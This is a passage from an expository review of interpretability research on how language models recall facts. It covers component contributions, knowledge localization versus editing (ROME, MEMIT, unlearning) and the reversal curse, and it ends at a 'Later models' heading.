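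Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that no single component has to get the answer right. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. An experimenter can calculate how much each attention head or MLP contributes to each word's score, because the residual stream is a sum and the step from the final vector to the vocabulary scores is close to linear. The same method splits a head's contribution into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens.

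For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", *Summing Up the Facts* describes four sources of the answer "Italy", all acting at the last token.

*Subject heads* read mainly from "Colosseum" and promote things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome, whatever the question is. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball", which Chughtai and colleagues call a misfire.

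*Relation heads* read mainly from "is in the country of" and promote many countries, largely regardless of the subject. When the prompt asked for the country of the Eiffel Tower, "France" ranked only eleventh among the words promoted by the most important relation head, behind "England" and "Netherlands". Swapping the outputs of the top relation heads between prompts about different subjects made little difference on average.

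*Mixed heads* attend to both the subject and the relation. One head in layer 23 added 0.960 to the score of "Italy" by attending to the tokens for the Colosseum and another 0.304 by attending to those for the relation.

The *MLPs* at the last token also promote many countries, without favouring the correct one.

The following table shows how such contributions can produce the right answer. All the scores in it are invented.

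| Source (invented scores) | Italy | Rome | Spain | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| MLPs | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Total | 7.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

On their own, the subject heads would produce "Rome", the relation heads "Spain" and the MLPs "Egypt". Only the mixed heads rank Italy first, but Italy scores fairly high with every source, so its total is well ahead. If the vocabulary contained only these four words, the softmax would give Italy a probability of about 88%. Without the mixed heads, Italy would still win with 5.0 points, but its probability would fall to about 69%. With only the relation heads and MLPs, the answer would be "Spain". This is one way a model could make a plausible guess about a landmark it has learned nothing about, much like the constant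 guess used as a baseline for LAMA.

The real model's rankings fit this account. After "Italy", its highest-scoring words for the Colosseum prompt were "Albania", a wrong country, and "Rome", which is correctly associated with the Colosseum but is not a country. Among components that raised the correct answer's score over the whole set of prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the increase, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. Each source's importance varied a lot with the relation. Removing the subject heads' direct contribution raised the model's prediction error by 250% for countries, but by only 17% for sports.

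Chughtai and colleagues suggest that adding up several simple calculations may be easier for a network than performing one long one. They compare it to testing whether a number is divisible by six, which a network could do without memorising the multiples of six. It could give one point if the number is even and one if it is divisible by three, subtract 1.5, and answer yes if the result is positive. Six gets 0.5, while four and nine get −0.5 because each passes only one test.

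In Geva and colleagues' three-step account, the relation reaches the last token first and then guides what the heads extract from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues disagree, having found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, all of them related to countries. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) supports a larger role for the relation. In prompts about facts that change over time, changing the relation changed which heads read from the subject, and the heads most sensitive to this change helped produce the correct answer. Upper MLP layers also used the date to favor the object that was correct for that year, so late MLPs can do more than promote every answer of the right type.

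The four sources may also depend on model size. In Pythia-6.9b, a relation head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's tokens. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped those tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every player. The larger model had evidently moved information about the player into the words "plays the sport of". Chughtai and colleagues don't claim to have found every mechanism, and they call the boundaries between their types of head somewhat arbitrary. Most of their prompts also have answers from well-defined categories, such as countries and sports, which a component can easily promote as a whole.

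### Differences between model families

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* applied tests like these to 17 models. Removing early MLP outputs did the most damage in most GPT models, while removing early attention outputs did the most in most Qwen models. The study's other tests make the contrast less clear.

In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring the early attention outputs after damaging the subject recovered much of the answer's probability, which agrees with the removal test. The study then restored the subject's vector while holding one kind of module at its damaged values, as Meng and colleagues had done. Holding the most influential attention layers reduced the recovery by only 8.25%, while holding the MLP layers reduced it by 83.55%. By this measure, the Qwen model relied on MLPs even more than GPT-2 XL did, with a reduction of 69.52% in GPT-2 XL.

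The study attributes the disagreement to the test. If one attention layer fails, information can still travel through another, so damaging only a few layers may understate the role of attention. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the large effect of the MLPs. Attention and MLPs may both be necessary in Qwen, perhaps because early attention gathers the parts of a name before the MLPs look up its attributes. To check whether the length of names was responsible, the study used 100 prompts with single-token subjects. The Qwen model still depended more on early attention than the GPT models did, so gathering the parts of a name cannot be the whole reason.

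None of the design features the study compared explains the difference either. LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B use the same type of attention and have MLPs of similar size, yet recall depends on different modules in each. The number of attention heads and vocabulary size don't predict which modules recall depends on, which leaves training as a possible cause. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) later examined a newer Qwen model, but they intervened on whole layers, so their results don't separate attention from MLPs.

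### Combining features and recalling them

The word "retrieval" implies that a model looks up something stored in its weights. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, asks when this description is appropriate. Researchers have usually described neural networks as combining simple features into complex ones, which Beckmann calls *feature combination*. An image network, for example, detects edges and combines them into a circle. Its weights specify a pattern to look for, and it would be odd to say that the network retrieves information about circles from them. When a model writes a biography of Michael Jordan from a short prompt, however, the content isn't in the input, so it must come from the weights. Beckmann calls this *feature recall*.

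A single MLP layer can both identify a subject and recall facts about it. In Beckmann's simplified example, the first matrix combines the features "Michael" and "Jordan" into one feature for the basketball player, and the second matrix uses that feature to activate "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". A model can also recall part of a word's meaning, as a feature for "bachelor" may activate "unmarried", or a false association that training left in the weights.

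The two descriptions are hard to separate mathematically. Suppose a layer has input features for Michael Jordan and the Colosseum, and output features for basketball, Chicago and Italy. The weights from Jordan are (3, 2, 0) and those from the Colosseum are (0, 0, 3), and these form the two rows of a matrix. If only Jordan is active, the input is (1, 0). We can calculate the output by rows, adding one copy of Jordan's row to zero copies of the Colosseum's, which gives (3, 2, 0). This looks like recalling what the weights store about Jordan. We can also calculate it by columns, working out each output separately from all the inputs. Basketball gets 1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 3, Chicago gets 2 and Italy gets 0. This looks like combining inputs, but it is the same calculation with the same result.

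Beckmann sees two possible responses. One is to treat recall and combination as interpretations, each more useful in some cases than in others. The other is to look for a measurable difference in trained networks. He proposes a *connectivity ratio* for each output feature k:

CR(k) = maxᵢ |wᵢₖ| / Σᵢ |wᵢₖ|

Here wᵢₖ is the weight from input feature i to output feature k. A ratio near 1 means one input supplies nearly all the weight, which suggests recall. A low ratio means many inputs contribute, which suggests combination. Researchers would first have to identify the features, since individual neurons usually take part in several. Beckmann leaves it to researchers to test whether the ratio clearly separates recall from combination in real networks.

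As defined, the ratio would misclassify some clear cases of recall. A model that knows 200 basketball players might have an equally strong weight from each player to "plays basketball". The ratio would then be 1/200, even though the model recalls the sport from one player at a time. Beckmann also mentions a version that multiplies each weight by how active its input is on a given text. This version looks more promising because it would give 1 for a sentence about Jordan alone. It would also make recall a description of what a layer does on a particular text, rather than a permanent property of its weights.

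The additive account includes both recall and combination. A relation head that promotes dozens of countries in response to "is in the country of" is a good example of recall, since one input brings out many outputs. The final score for "Italy" is a combination, because many components contribute to it.

### Whether a fact has one location

The enrichment step alone involves several layers. Hochman and colleagues looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, they replaced the subject's vectors at some layers with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" instead of "English", its answer did not depend on how those layers processed Merkel's name.

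On average, processing at the subject was sufficient by about layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen. Counting the initial token vector as one step, the minimal sequence averaged 5.91 steps in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen. It skipped at least one layer in 33.1% of the LLaMA cases and 78.6% of the Qwen cases. When only the subject's last vector in the sequence was kept and the earlier ones came from the other person's prompt, the answer was wrong in 44.5% of cases in LLaMA and 56.05% in Qwen, so later positions apparently read from the subject at several layers.

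Hochman and colleagues also found a second sufficient sequence for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. The second sequence was usually longer and deeper in the network. They conclude that the view of facts as stored in specific MLP layers is "simplistic and misleading". Their search did not try every combination of layers, so there may be more sequences. It is also unclear whether the models ever use the alternatives when nobody intervenes.

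To say that the Colosseum is in Italy, the model therefore needs weights in several early layers, weights in the heads that read the subject, and components that promote countries in general. The components that promote countries help with any question about a country, so they aren't specific to the Colosseum's location. No single part of the network holds the whole triple, but the distinction between string and entity associations still stands, because an entity association can survive rewording while depending on many separate weights.

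## Whether knowing where a fact is stored helps to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no connection between where tracing locates a particular fact and where editing that fact works best. Meng and colleagues had based ROME on the idea that a fact can be changed by finding where the model stores it and editing that place. They supported this with averages, since edits generalised best in roughly the layers that stood out in tracing, but they didn't test whether the trace of one particular fact shows where to edit it.

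### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

Hase and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that the model completed correctly, so that there was knowledge to locate. For each fact they traced the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They also used ROME to insert a false object at nine layers, from the first to the last.

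They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false object, as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

An edit that raises the probability from 2% to 90% scores 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90. They scaled the traces similarly, dividing the indirect effect by the total effect, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. In one of their examples, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring some layers brought it back to 46.2%, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

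At most layers, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was close to zero, although it should be positive if a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse on the facts that tracing placed there. Many facts also had their strongest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9 (counting from 1), the range that MEMIT edits, although edits in that range worked well. Where the effect peaks depends partly on how many layers the experimenters restore at once.

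Hase and colleagues then used regression to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, the tracing effect 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer therefore explained only 0.1 percentage points more of the variation.

These figures are less striking than they look, because ROME rarely fails on this measure. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Most of the variation must therefore come from the last layer, which leaves little for the traces to explain. Paraphrase scores are a better test here because they varied more within each layer. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation in these scores, and adding the trace raised this to 30.3%, a larger contribution than for rewrite scores but still a small one.

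The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on questions from zsRE, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. One possible explanation was that most facts are spread over so many layers that an edit anywhere changes part of them. To check this, the researchers looked separately at the 74 facts with traces concentrated in a few layers, but the trace added only 0.2 points for these facts too.

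### How averages can agree when single facts do not

The averages that Meng and colleagues reported are compatible with these correlations. The following table shows how, using invented scores for four facts at three layers.

| Invented scores | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Tracing effect, fact C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
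| Tracing effect, fact D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average tracing effect | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Edit success, the same for every fact | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

On average, tracing and editing both score highest in the middle layer and lowest in the late one. But editing each fact in the layer where its own trace peaks would mean editing C in the early layer and D in the late layer, for an average success of 0.775. Editing all four facts in the middle layer gives 0.9. The individual traces don't help in choosing a layer, because an edit at any given layer works equally well for all four facts.

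*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports a pattern like the one in the bottom row of the table. The same layer was the best one to edit for most of the facts in its experiments, whatever they were about.

Studies of newer kinds of model have given mixed results on whether edits work better in layers with stronger traces. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.98 between trace strength and edit success across the layers of LLaDA. In Dream, another model of the same type, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than the traces suggested. In models that process speech as well as text, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that the layers and words with stronger traces also gave better edits.

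These positive results are a reason to use an average trace when choosing layers for a whole model, as *Moir* (2026) does with 100 CounterFact prompts per model. The choice may need updating after further training. In a Qwen3 model, *Moir* found that the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after developers trained the model to follow instructions.

A single fact's trace may also be too unstable to guide an edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location with three differently worded prompts and found the peak at layers 16, 12 and 20. For the Space Needle, changing "is located in downtown" to "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only two facts, but they show a problem for methods like ROME, which have to choose one layer for all wordings.

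### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Causal tracing restores a true answer after the input has been damaged, whereas ROME inserts a false answer for an intact input. Hase and colleagues suspected that this mismatch might explain their result, so they tried four other editing tasks. For one of their prompts, which asks where the Autonomous University of Madrid is, the standard task changes the answer from "Spain" to "Sweden".

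*Tracing Reversal* makes the model respond to the intact prompt with the answer it gave when noise had damaged the subject. *Fact Erasure* lowers the probability of "Spain", and *Fact Amplification* raises it. *Fact Forcing* adds noise to the subject, as tracing does, and changes the weights so that the model answers "Spain" despite the noise.

The table shows how much of the variation in GPT-J's rewrite scores, in percentage points, the trace explained beyond what the choice of layer already explained. MEMIT, used here on one fact at a time, spread each edit over five layers.

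| Editing task | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard task | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tracing Reversal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact Erasure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact Amplification | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fact Forcing | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The result for erasure is perhaps the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should be especially useful for removing it. The link between tracing and editing success was clearest in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where the trace added about 3 points. Fact Amplification also raises the probability of the true answer, but it starts from an intact prompt, and the link there was much weaker. Hase and colleagues therefore attribute the link in Fact Forcing to its noisy input. Fact Forcing has little practical use, and even for it they found that always editing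 an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the traces.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing show different things. Tracing shows where a model's activations carry information about a fact as it processes a prompt, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute, a hypothesis they summarise as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

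But they also point out that later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and that swapping layers arbitrarily can badly damage a model. It is therefore not obvious why an edit should work at so many depths.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe one way that editing a layer could change a fact the layer doesn't help recall. An MLP's second matrix maps its input to fewer dimensions, so it has to ignore many directions in the activations. In one model they studied, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions had no effect on the layer's output. The activations for two landmarks can differ along an ignored direction even if the layer doesn't help recall where either landmark is.

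Suppose an MLP has two middle units and its second matrix is (0, 1), so its output is the second unit's activation. A positive output pushes the model towards "Rome". Let the activations be (2, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (0, 0) for the Colosseum. The output is 0 for both, so the layer plays no part in recalling either location, and replacing the Eiffel Tower's activations with the Colosseum's would change nothing. But changing the matrix to (0.5, 1) makes the output 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the Eiffel Tower and leaves it at 0 for the Colosseum. This edit makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by using the first unit's activation, which already differed between the two landmarks but had no effect on the output.

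Makelov and colleagues found that, in factual recall, changing a layer's activations along one carefully chosen direction could change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome", while replacing all of the layer's activations had a negligible effect. Such a change opens up a route they call a *dormant pathway*. They also showed that ROME's edits in a wide range of GPT-2 XL's middle layers are approximately equivalent to changes along a single direction. ROME could therefore change a fact by editing a layer that had no role in storing it, though this doesn't show that its edits usually work this way.

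Hase and colleagues caution that they tested only two models, the larger with 6 billion parameters, on short English prompts about a limited set of relations. Their methods also treated each layer as a unit, so a more precise method might still find a location worth editing.

### Whether a successful edit is evidence of location

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores something by editing that location and showing that the model's behaviour changes as expected. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this practice on truthfulness instead of single facts. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions. An earlier study had trained classifiers to find 16 heads whose activations separated true answers from false ones, and had made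 the model more truthful by shifting those activations.

Wang and Veitch first repeated the experiment with sets of 16 random heads, which did much worse than the selected ones. They then replaced the simple shift with edits that they optimised by training the model to prefer true answers. With these edits, the random heads were often as good as the selected ones, and the selected ones did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. The selected heads had seemed clearly special in the first comparison because its edits were far from the best possible ones.

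Wang and Veitch also tried editing 24 single heads chosen at random. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, though none of the five had stood out in the classifier tests. They argue that a place isn't a location in any useful sense if editing it works no better than editing one chosen at random.

Truthfulness is a general tendency and probably involves more of the network than a single fact, such as where the Space Needle is, so the result may not carry over to single facts. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. But facts need the same test, in which experimenters edit the proposed storage site and compare the result with the best edits available elsewhere, because a weak editing method can make one place look special.

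### When a more precise location helped

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that the location of an edit can matter a good deal when researchers choose it by studying how recall works. Causal tracing measures only the effect on the final answer, so they suspected that it tends to pick out the components that extract an attribute instead of the earlier MLPs that supply it. Editing those components might hide a fact but leave it in the activations, where a differently worded question could still retrieve it. They therefore edited only the MLP layers that look facts up.

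One of their tests covered the sports played by 1,567 athletes and used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They trained classifiers to identify an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and selected the MLP layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only these layers to make the model name a different sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned a similar number of weights in components that causal tracing had selected, and separately fine-tuned the whole model.

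On multiple-choice questions, a format not used in the editing, accuracy on the new answers was more than 40% higher after edits to the lookup layers than after the other methods. Guo and colleagues also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the original information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited using causal tracing.

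The advantage of editing the lookup layers depends on the task and the test. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, for example, most methods performed about equally well. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers again did best on multiple-choice questions, but the relearning test showed no difference between the methods because none of the edited models regained the original facts.

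Guo and colleagues also confirmed the doubts about causal tracing, finding that edits guided by it and similar methods often did no better than updating the whole model. Finding layers that a group of facts has in common worked better. This is compatible with the GPT-J results, which came from tracing each fact separately.

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact, so it is also hard to tell whether a method has found the right place. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the place themselves. They continued training two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the personal details of 1,200 invented people in six groups. They let training on each group change only a randomly chosen 5% of the weights in most of the network, with no overlap between groups. They then tested *unlearning* methods, which aim to remove chosen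 information from a trained model and leave the rest.

Their main measure of targeting is the probability that a weight holding the information scores higher than one outside the chosen set. The scores are based on how each method changed the weights. A result of 1 means perfect targeting, and 0.5 means no targeting. When removing email addresses from the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. A simpler method that was given the correct locations scored 0.915, which is unsurprising because it could edit only those weights. Judged only by the models' answers, SimNPO removed the addresses almost as well as the simpler method.

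The difference became clearer when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details and then tried to extract the removed addresses. The model edited at the known locations leaked the fewest addresses, while the one edited with AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME and MEMIT, leaked many more. For phone numbers and driving licences, however, SimNPO prevented extraction as well as editing at the known locations did.

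The experiment shows that knowing where information is stored can help to change it when the information has a definite place and that place is known. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee either condition, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that memories may not be very localised in ordinary models. They also cite 2025 work by Lee and colleagues that found no causal link between successful unlearning and editing the weights that localisation methods select.

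Attempts to choose a location separately for each input have had modest results so far. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested this approach in Gemma3, a model that handles images and text. Compared with editing layers selected by causal tracing, it raised the success rate of edits from 95.22% to 96.00% but lowered a measure of how well they generalised from 93.33% to 91.09%. Training can also change which components matter. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that methods based on gradients, which measure how small changes in weights would affect the output, better predict which components will matter after training.

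### What "stored here" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "stored". When researchers say that a layer stores a fact, they may mean any of the following:

- The layer *carries the information*, so its activations can reveal or restore the answer.
- The layer is *needed for the answer*, so the model does worse without it.
- The layer is *editable*, so changing its weights or activations can change the answer.
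- The layer is the *only such place*, so no other layer would do.

The experiments support different senses of the word, as the table shows. The same distinctions apply to the experiments on neurons, heads or individual weights.

| Experiment | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Restoring activations, by Meng and colleagues | The place carries the information |
| Reading sports from activations, by Guo and colleagues | The place carries the information |
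| Removing MLP outputs, by Geva and colleagues | The place is needed, at least in part |
| Switching off knowledge neurons, by Dai and colleagues | The place is needed, at least in part |
| Using ROME at many layers, by Hase and colleagues | Many places are editable, so none is the only one |
| Optimising edits at random heads, by Wang and Veitch | Many places are editable, so none is the only one |
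| Confining personal details to chosen weights, by Boglioni and colleagues | There can be only one place, if researchers arrange it in training |

A place can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. In the example with the two-unit MLP, the layer is editable although it isn't needed for the original answer. A layer can also carry information that the model doesn't need, because another route leads to the same answer. Hochman and colleagues found a second sufficient sequence of layers for most facts, which suggests that this may be common.

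Which sense of "stored" matters depends on the purpose of the edit. To make GPT-J answer "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is, a developer needs only one layer where the edit works, and the model has many. To remove someone's phone number, the developer has to remove it from every place that carries it, or a new question or further training may bring it back. Hase and colleagues measured erasure by how far the probability of the correct answer fell, but an edit can lower that probability by hiding the fact without removing it. Their finding that traces don't help with erasure therefore leaves open whether knowing more accurately where a fact is stored would help to remove it completely.

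## The reversal curse and how it was measured

ROME's edits work in only one direction, and in 2023 Berglund and colleagues asked whether facts that a model learns from text have the same limitation. They ran three experiments on GPT-3, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-1 models, with GPT-3.5 included for comparison. These models are all old now, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Descriptions of invented people

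For the first experiment, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write names and descriptions of fictional people, then paired them at random, so that Uriah Hawthorne, for example, became the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They wrote 30 of these facts with the name first and another 30 with the description first, wording each fact 30 ways but always keeping its order. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on all 3,600 sentences and then tested it on the first two groups with ten new wordings per fact.

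The table shows how often the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer.

| Order in training | Question in the trained order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. When the order was reversed, the model did worse than the 3.3% expected from picking at random among the 30 names in a group.

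A model could score zero and still have learned a weak link from description to name. If training had raised the probability of the correct name from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 300, the model would still almost never give that name as its answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore took the facts trained with the name first, gave the model the description, and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no statistically significant difference in any of 12 training runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3. In 11 of the runs, the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one, so the results don't suggest even a small positive effect.

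Berglund and colleagues also tried to eliminate the failure by varying the training settings, repeating the experiment with Llama-7b, and enlarging the dataset to about 40,000 documents. With the larger dataset, the smallest GPT-3 scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% in the opposite order. They acknowledge that these attempts can't rule out that some other way of training would work.

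### Reversed instructions

Another experiment used instructions instead of descriptions. The instructions came in two forms that tell the model to do the same thing. One set gave the question first, as in 'Answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web"', and the other gave the answer first, as in 'Answer with "Charlotte's Web" when you see "What was your favorite book as a child?"'.

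Each set covered 1,100 questions. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, to show the model how to apply the instructions. Berglund and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama-1 on the remaining 100. The models answered more than 80% correctly after training on question-first instructions, but fewer than 7% after training on answer-first instructions. The researchers attributed the second figure to chance. It is higher than random guessing would give, but a model can sometimes answer correctly by picking a learned answer that suits the question.

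### Which questions reverse a fact

The phrase "A is B" covers several kinds of relation, and a model can't be expected to reverse all of them. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a more exact definition. If training presents the fact A R B, where R is a relation, the test should ask for A given B and the inverse relation R⁻¹, which holds from B to A exactly when R holds from A to B.

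| Kind of relation | Trained statement | Reverse query | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" | Who composed "Abyssal Melodies"? | One |
| Converse relations | Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer | One or more |
| Many-to-one | The Space Needle is in Seattle | Name a landmark in Seattle | Many |

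The two sides of an identity statement can be swapped around the word "is" if the description fits only one person. Reversing a relation such as motherhood also requires replacing it with its converse, so "Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother" becomes "Cruise is Pfeiffer's child" or "son". The same applies to location, so a model that learned "The Space Needle is in Seattle" would be wrong to claim that Seattle is in the Space Needle.

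Many-to-one relations cause a further problem because the reverse query has no single answer. Suppose a model knew 200 landmarks in Seattle and, when asked for one, named each equally often. It would name the Space Needle only 0.5% of the time. A test that accepted only "Space Needle" would score it close to zero, although the model had linked Seattle to all 200 landmarks. Comparing probabilities would be fairer, because the model should assign the Space Needle a far higher probability than a landmark in Paris. Many of the facts used in tracing and editing experiments, such as those about cities and mother tongues, are many-to-one.

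Berglund and colleagues tested identity relations in their first experiment and parent-child relations in their experiment on real people. They left other reversible relations for later work, including spatial ones (if a cup is on a table, the table is under the cup).

### Real celebrities and their parents

The experiment behind the Tom Cruise example involved no fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb. It was right 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child. Since it might correctly name the celebrity's sibling, they asked ten times and counted a success if the celebrity came up at least once. GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the pairs. A figure in the paper gives 28%, possibly because it averages over the ten tries, as it does for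 GPT-3.5.

The two percentages have different bases. The 79% is a share of all the parents GPT-4 was asked to name, while the 33% is a share of only the pairs for which it had already named the parent. GPT-4 necessarily scored 100% in the first direction on those pairs, so some of the gap comes from how the researchers chose them.

This experiment is only indirect evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers knew that the model had seen each fact in only one order. For real people, they could only assume that texts usually name the celebrity before the parent. If GPT-4's training text often said that Pfeiffer's son was Tom Cruise, its failure would be ordinary forgetting. When GPT-4 did name a parent's child, its training text may have stated the fact in that order. "Tom Cruise" is also a much more common name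 in text than "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", so a model has had far more opportunity to learn what goes with it.

OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which could also have lowered its score. Berglund and colleagues checked this with Llama-1 models, which had not had such training, and found that they too were much better at naming the parent than the child. Training to withhold private information therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the test doesn't show in which orders the training texts stated these relationships.

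### Models trained from scratch

Researchers can know exactly what a model has read if they write all of its training text themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) did this in *Physics of Language Models*, which appeared within days of Berglund and colleagues' paper. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Every biography began with the person's name, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and continued with the other facts. They then trained small versions of the GPT-2 and Llama designs on these biographies.

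Allen-Zhu and Li call the reverse task *inverse search*. In its easiest form, they gave the model all six facts about a person and asked only for the first name. They trained the models on everyone's biographies and on such questions about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. The models' failure therefore wasn't due to unfamiliarity with this kind of question.

Accuracy on the second half was close to zero, even when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the start of every sentence. It was also close to zero with 5 million people and models about five times larger. Accuracy improved only when the researchers moved the name after some of the other facts in the training text, which meant the question was no longer a reverse query.

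Some of their questions fit more than one person. With 67,200 possible birth dates for 100,000 people, each date is shared by an average of 1.5 people, so a model that knew everyone's birthday could still name the wrong person. This overlap would lower a good score, but not to zero, and a question that lists all six facts almost always fits just one person.

These results extend the reversal curse from fine-tuning to pretraining, at least for small models and uniform biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude more broadly that language models trained to predict text from left to right cannot do inverse search at all unless the training data contains the knowledge in reverse. Real training data is much less uniform than these biographies, and important facts usually appear in more than one order.

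They also tested GPT-4 between June and September 2023. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) give the scores in a shorter conference version of *Physics of Language Models*.

| What GPT-4 had to supply | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| The birth date of a person on Wikipedia, or the name from the date, city and occupation | 99% | 42% |
| The next or the previous sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* | 65.9% | 0.8% |
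| The last or the first character of a four-character Chinese idiom | 90.6% | 17.6% |
| The second or the first line of a well-known Chinese couplet | 66.5% | 7.3% |

The first row covers 4,779 people whose birth dates GPT-3.5 had already given correctly, so the choice again favours the forward direction. The other rows test memory for a sequence of words more than knowledge of a fact. The idioms are perhaps the most informative of these, because the model is given three of the four characters and has to supply only the first. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that an average Chinese person with a middle-school education would get it right more than 80% of the time, though they did not test this.

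GPT-4 could often name the Bible verse that comes before a given one by writing down the number of the given verse, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number. Verse numbers appear both before and after the text in many sources, so each step was a forward query. Testers who let a model write out intermediate steps may therefore be measuring its skill at finding such workarounds.

### Later models

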